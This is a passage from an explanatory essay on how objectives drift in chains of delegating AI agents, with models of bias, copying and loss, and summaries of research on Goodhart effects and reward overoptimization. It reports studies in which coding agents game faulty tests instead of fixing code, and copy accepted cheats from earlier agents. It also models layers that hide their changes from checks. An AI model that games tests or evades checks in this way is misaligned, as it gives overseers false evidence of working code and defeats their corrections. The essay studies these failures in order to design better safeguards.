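That comparison probably exaggerates the effect, because a record is more likely to stay free of cheats on problems that invite little cheating. The team instructions also mattered, because they said that code which passed the visible tests would be accepted. When agents working alone were given that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated. A later experiment avoids both problems by planting the record. One accepted cheat raised the cheating rate from 44% to 96% for GPT-5.6 Luna, the model used in most of the experiments, from 9% to 86% for the older GPT-4.1, and from 17% to 58% for GPT-5.6 Terra. Claude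 Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

Approval explains part of the effect. Copying fell from 96% to 68% when a line stated that an audit had reversed the acceptance. But when an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them still cheated. Vaid's other explanation is that agents see a method that works in the record. An agent can learn the method from a rejected cheat as well as from an accepted one.

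Warnings worked best before the record labelled a cheat as accepted. When the record contained one cheat and no labels, 61 of 80 agents cheated if they received no warning, 12 did after one warning from an honest teammate, and 2 did after two. Once the record had labelled the cheat as accepted, 82% cheated despite a warning. Vaid recommends labelling work as accepted only after it passes hidden tests.

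Cheating also spread through networks of 256 agents, each of which saw unlabelled work from six neighbours. When there was one planted cheater and honest agents stayed silent, the share of agents who cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. But none of the 3,055 agents cheated on a second problem, so the spread depends heavily on the task.

The experiment most relevant to a relay tested whether agents would cheat on a new task. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated on a second problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of those whose first record was empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32% respectively. A brief may therefore pass on much less of this influence than a shared record does.

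All the tasks were programming problems with one faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments. Vaid tested only one model from Anthropic, and notes that another study found an earlier Claude model copying cheats far more often than GPT-5.5. The percentages are therefore poor estimates for other chains, but the experiments show clearly that how a model behaves when working alone can be a bad guide to how it behaves in a team.

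### A bias that depends on incentives or on the layer above

In the recursion, b is no longer a constant if a layer chooses it. Suppose a layer gains g for each unit by which it shifts the brief, and loses F per unit if a check catches it. Suppose also that larger shifts are increasingly hard to justify, at a cost of c·b²/2. If checks happen with probability p, the layer does best with

b = (g − p·F) / c

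until p reaches g/F, after which it has no reason to shift the brief at all. With g/c = 0.2 and F/c = 1, the bias is 0.2 without checks, as in the director's chain. Checking 10% of briefs halves it, which lowers the average deviation after ten layers from 2.0 to 1.0 even before anyone corrects a brief. Checking 20% removes it.

An unintended bias wouldn't respond in this way, so an experimenter can tell the two apart by having a layer restate the same briefs under different scoring rules, or when it does and doesn't expect a check. But deterrence only works if the layer reacts to penalties, and a deployed model doesn't learn from a penalty unless the developer retrains it or its context mentions the consequences.

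Deterrence can also backfire if a layer can hide its changes. Suppose the penalty removes the visible bias of 0.2, but half of it returns in a form that no check detects. The average deviation then grows by 0.1 per layer without limit. Without the penalty, the bias would stay visible at 0.2, and giving the original a weight of 0.1 at each layer would hold the average deviation below 2.0. The penalty therefore gives a smaller average deviation only up to 16 layers.

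If a layer copies the conduct of the one above it, b varies along the chain. Let q(k) be the probability that layer k breaks a rule, q₀ the probability after an honest layer, and q₁ the probability after a layer that broke the rule and had its work accepted. Then

q(k+1) = q₀ + (q₁ − q₀)·q(k)

which settles at q₀ / (1 − q₁ + q₀). With Vaid's rates for zero and one accepted cheats, and a first layer that has seen none, a hypothetical chain would develop as follows:

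| Layer | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5.6 Terra | GPT-5.6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 17% | 44% |
| 2 | 16% | 24% | 67% |
| 5 | 29% | 28% | 88% |
| 10 | 36% | 29% | 92% |

GPT-4.1 cheats about half as often as Terra at first, but more often by the fifth layer because it is more easily influenced. Testing the two models as single agents would therefore give the wrong ranking for a long chain.

If each violation moves the brief by one unit, ten layers of GPT-4.1 would move it by 2.7 units on average, compared with 0.9 if no layer copied another. With copying, the average grows faster than linearly at first, then nearly linearly, by about 0.39 units per layer. The chance that no layer breaks the rule is 39% in both cases, because copying can begin only after a first violation. Copying makes no difference where a single violation ruins the work, but where violations add up, it triples the average damage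 over ten layers. Keeping the accepted work of earlier layers out of each new layer's context should bring q₁ closer to q₀.

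## Turning deviation into lost value

The models so far predict how far a brief moves from the original objective. The error from noise grows as the square root of depth, and the error from bias grows in proportion to depth. The loss to the director's company depends on how value falls with that distance.

Suppose the director chose the best balance between savings and service. Near the top of a smooth curve the slope is almost zero, so a small deviation costs very little, and the loss grows with its square:

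loss = k·x²

If the loss is k times the squared deviation, its average over many chains is k·(n²b² + nσ²), so the expected loss from noise grows with n and the loss from bias with n². Loss grows at the same rate as deviation only if it is proportional to the size of the deviation.

Other tasks have a tolerance. Suppose the company loses nothing while the deviation stays within 5 units either way, and loses a major contract beyond that. With bias alone, the director's chain would be harmless up to the 25th layer and fail every time after it. Noise blurs this jump:

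| Depth | Quadratic loss from noise (k = 1) | Quadratic loss from bias | Chance of exceeding the tolerance, bias only | Noise only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.04 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 5 | 5 | 1 | 0% | 2.5% | 4% |
| 10 | 10 | 4 | 0% | 11% | 18% |
| 25 | 25 | 25 | 0% | 32% | 52% |
| 100 | 100 | 400 | 100% | 62% | 94% |

More than half of the 25-layer chains would fail, but an engineer who tested only five-layer chains would see 4% of them fail and might think the design nearly safe.

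### Effort in a slightly wrong direction

Loss also depends on how hard the agents at the bottom pursue the brief. As an illustration, suppose they spend an effort R in a direction that is off by an angle θ. The useful part of the effort is R·cos θ. The sideways part is R·sin θ, and it does harm in proportion to its square:

value = R·cos θ − c·(R·sin θ)²

Setting the derivative with respect to R to zero gives the best effort,

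R = cos θ / (2c·sin²θ)

At twice this effort, the value is back to zero. For small angles, sin θ is close to θ, so doubling the error cuts the best effort to about a quarter. With c = 0.01, the best effort is about 4,990 at θ = 0.1 radians (about 6 degrees) and about 1,240 at θ = 0.2.

| Effort | Value at θ = 0.1 | Value at θ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 98 | 94 |
| 1,000 | 895 | 585 |
| 2,500 | 1,865 | −17 |
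| 5,000 | 2,483 | −4,967 |

Doubling the error reduces the value by less than 5% at an effort of 100, but at an effort of 5,000 it turns a large gain into a loss twice as big.

If the errors are biased, so that each layer turns the brief by the same small angle, θ grows in proportion to the depth n, and the best effort falls as 1/n². If the errors are random, θ² grows in proportion to n on average, and the best effort falls only as 1/n. Doubling the depth therefore cuts the best effort to about a quarter if the errors are biased, and to about half if they are random.

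*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) also measures error as an angle, between the reward an agent optimizes and the true reward. In its small simulated worlds, each way of behaving is a point in a many-sided solid, and each reward is a direction. If the angle is below 90 degrees, moving in the direction of the optimized reward at first raises the true reward too. When the agent reaches a face of the solid, the limit of what is possible, it can only move along that face, which may lower the true reward.

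The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of Karwowski and colleagues' experiments, so strong optimization of a wrong objective often does no such harm. They also derived a rule that an agent should stop when its gain per unit of movement falls below sin θ times the largest gain possible in any direction. The rule prevented every fall, but it reduced the reward by between 10% and 44% on average, depending on the environment. It also requires an upper limit on θ, which a developer of a relay would have to estimate by scoring briefs.

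### When the brief omits an item

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) studied incomplete objectives in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. In their model, a person values several attributes of the world, but an AI system's objective includes only some of them. More of any attribute is better, but limited resources force trade-offs. The system keeps increasing its objective's value for as long as it can. If this process converges, every omitted attribute is at its minimum, because otherwise the system could trade some of it for more of an included attribute.

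That may be tolerable, so their main theorem adds two conditions. First, changing the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is impossible or undesirable, as can happen with diminishing returns and rising costs. Second, at least one attribute the objective omits must be able to fall low enough, where how low depends on the level of utility chosen as a threshold. Optimizing any fixed, incomplete objective, by any method, then eventually brings the person's utility below that threshold. In their example, a content recommender has four attributes that matter, but its objective mentions only two. Total utility ends up lower than it started, whichever two the objective mentions.

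In the director's chain, the rule against refusing refunds is missing from 23% of briefs after five layers. Agents working from such a brief can save money by refusing refunds, and the brief gives no limit on how many they can refuse. The first condition plausibly holds, since each further saving is worth less to the director than the last. The second is less certain, because the number of refunds can't fall below zero. Refusing every refund might do little harm to a seller of cheap goods but could bring lawsuits against an airline. Counting the surviving items would give the same loss in both cases, one item in 20.

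The theorem assumes that only the stated objective guides the system, but a language model might pay refunds without being told to. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, allow for this by modeling an agent whose choices depend partly on its score and partly on what the principal wants. They prove that the agent still puts too little effort into whatever the score omits.

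The loss in value depends on how much weight the agent gives the score. Suppose two goals matter equally, each yields value equal to the square root of the effort spent on it, and the score covers only one. If the score has half the weight in the agent's choices, the agent puts 80% of its effort into the scored goal and delivers 95% of the best possible value. If the score has 90% of the weight, the scored goal takes 99% of the effort and the value falls to 77% of the best possible.

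Training on checklists provides some evidence of what happens when a model is optimised against an incomplete brief. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a small model to answer medical questions, using another model to grade each answer against a checklist. The checklists they analysed put 90% of the weight on things to include and about 9% on mistakes or things to avoid. Even with an accurate grader, the training made answers worse in ways the checklists barely covered. Judges who used the checklist preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts, but judges without it preferred the original model on 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, completeness rose by 1.07 points, while factual correctness fell by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91.

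Part of the problem may be that the grader scores checklist items one at a time and adds them up. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), similar training cut a model's score from 54.1 to 26.0 on doctors' criteria that the training had left out. The drop was nearly 40% smaller when the grader judged the same checklist as a whole. An agent that handles the items in a brief separately could similarly satisfy each one and miss their common purpose. A complete checklist isn't enough either if the grader is lenient. *MetaRubric* (2026) found that graders gave credit for requirements entirely missing from the answer.

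### Overoptimizing a learned reward

The best-known measurements of harm from optimization come from reward models, which developers train to predict which of two answers people will prefer. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced people with a large reward model and treated its scores as the truth. They trained smaller reward models on its judgements, optimized GPT-3 models against these, and measured how the true score changed.

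They measured the amount of optimization by the KL divergence, which describes how far a model's outputs have moved from those of the original model. With d as its square root, the true score followed

R(d) = d·(α − β·d)

when they generated n answers and kept the one with the highest score (best-of-n), and

R(d) = d·(α − β·log d)

when they used reinforcement learning. In both formulas α is the initial benefit and β the damage from overoptimization. The first has the same form as the angle example and peaks at d = α/(2β). The second peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1).

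Gao and colleagues chose the first formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000, though 60 times as many answers raise d only from 2.4 to 3.2. Larger reward models and more training data gave better true scores. When they optimized a larger language model against the same reward model, the true score peaked at almost the same d, so a more capable model didn't overoptimize sooner.

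Later studies found the same rise and fall in other settings. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the second formula to training methods that have no separate reward model. In *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026), accuracy on school mathematics problems rose and then fell as the number of answers a reward model chose from increased. Penalizing unfamiliar answers removed the fall.

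Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, found the pattern in checklist training. On medical questions, the score from a stronger judge peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the score from the training judge climbed to 72%. On science questions, the stronger judge's score fell 21.5 points from its peak by step 600. Ignoring a random half of the checklist at every step reduced that fall to 16.4 points. Occasional checks of a relay could vary the requirements they cover in the same way, so that agents can't adapt to a fixed set.

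How much optimization an imperfect reward can support depends on how much information went into it. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive a limit on the true gain that grows roughly as

√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of human comparisons behind the reward model and K is the permitted KL divergence. The useful K therefore grows only with the logarithm of M. Going from 1,000 comparisons to a million doubles it, and raises the achievable gain by about 41%.

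Their experiments used up to 300,000 comparisons and support slow growth, but do not always support the square-root form. For the smallest reward model, √log M explained 99.2% of the variation and log M explained 99.0%. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), repeatedly retraining the reward model on new judgements as optimization proceeds slows overoptimization, but each round helps less. If briefs behave like reward models, adding detail to them is a slow way to make strong optimization safe.

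### Rare errors with very high scores

Optimizing two objectives with the same average error can produce very different results. Suppose an agent compares many plans, and each plan's score is its true value plus an independent error. If true values and errors follow bell curves of equal width, then on average half of any increase in score is an increase in true value. Choosing a higher-scoring plan therefore still helps on average, but by less than the difference in scores.

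*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that this depends on the tails of the error. A distribution is heavy-tailed if extreme values are much more common than an exponential decline would allow. If the error is independent of the true value and light-tailed, selecting for ever higher scores raises the expected true value without limit, provided that the true value has no upper limit. If the error's tail is sufficiently heavier than that of the true value, the expected true value falls back to the average of an unselected plan, because the highest scores come almost entirely from errors.

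Keeping a model close to its original behaviour doesn't prevent this. A model can raise its average score by 1 by producing an output worth 1,000 extra points once in 1,000 answers. If the original model had a one-in-a-million chance of producing such an output, as a heavy tail might allow, the KL divergence from the original model is about 0.006. If the scores followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, it would be about 500. A limit on divergence would therefore permit the change when the scores have a heavy tail, although it would block the same change under a bell curve.

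The two reward models that Kwa and colleagues tested looked light-tailed, and a search for high-scoring outputs in one of them found only modest gains. But *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) reports that optimization that exploited a reward model's weaknesses itself produced heavy tails, so tests on ordinary outputs may understate the risk.

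Kwa and colleagues also acknowledge that real errors probably depend on the true value. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) drops the assumption that the two are independent. It finds that the true value can still keep rising when it and the error both follow bell curves, but falls to zero under one kind of heavy-tailed error.

A brief has this kind of error if most plans that satisfy it are acceptable but a few exploit a large loophole. Suppose the director's order has become "cut the cost per enquiry". Most ways of doing this would also please the director, but flooding the system with trivial automated enquiries would score far better and save no money. An agent that compares five plans probably won't consider this plan, but one that searches thousands might choose it.

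### What keeps small deviations cheap

None of this means that every small deviation is dangerous. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) prove that, under certain conditions, a sufficiently capable agent with a fixed objective ends in catastrophe unless the objective contains an impractical amount of information about what people want. But they also prove a "Goldilocks' law": for any limit on how much information an objective can contain, some objective within that limit does better than no guidance, provided that optimization is weak enough. The proof shows that a suitable strength of optimization exists, but not how to find it.

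A delegation chain can remove the point at which agents stop optimizing, even though it doesn't make any single agent optimize harder. The director asked for savings of 10%, so an agent that reaches 10% has finished. If a layer shortens the request to "cut support costs", the agent can always cut more. Percentages were among the first details to disappear in Ghafouri and Ferrara's relays. Chains also often end with many agents working in parallel, and choosing the best of their results is a further round of optimization.

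Errors do less damage when actions are reversible and someone notices the errors in time. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that a person who regularly updates an incomplete objective can guarantee improvement, if the system wastes no resources and changes the world slowly compared with the updates. Adding layers doesn't make an action less reversible. The company can still pay a refund that an agent refused, though it may not win back the customer. But a longer chain can delay the reports that would alert the director, so agents working at the same speed do more damage between corrections.

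Limits on money, time or access still apply at any depth of delegation if software enforces them, but limits stated only in the brief can be lost like any other item in it.

Side constraints are the most vulnerable. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that if a system leaves every unmentioned attribute unchanged, any gain in a suitably chosen objective is a real gain. This is hard because nobody can list everything a brief leaves out. Even constraints the director wrote down may be passed on less accurately than the goal, because summaries often weaken constraints and can drop them while keeping the goal.

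No study has compared how fast goals and safeguards disappear from the same long chain, but these tendencies suggest that safeguards are often lost first. The chain would then lose its protection against small errors while those errors were still accumulating. Software can provide some of that protection even if the brief doesn't. For example, if agents need the director's approval to refuse more than 20 refunds, a brief that has lost the refund rule can cause at most 20 refusals before the director finds out.
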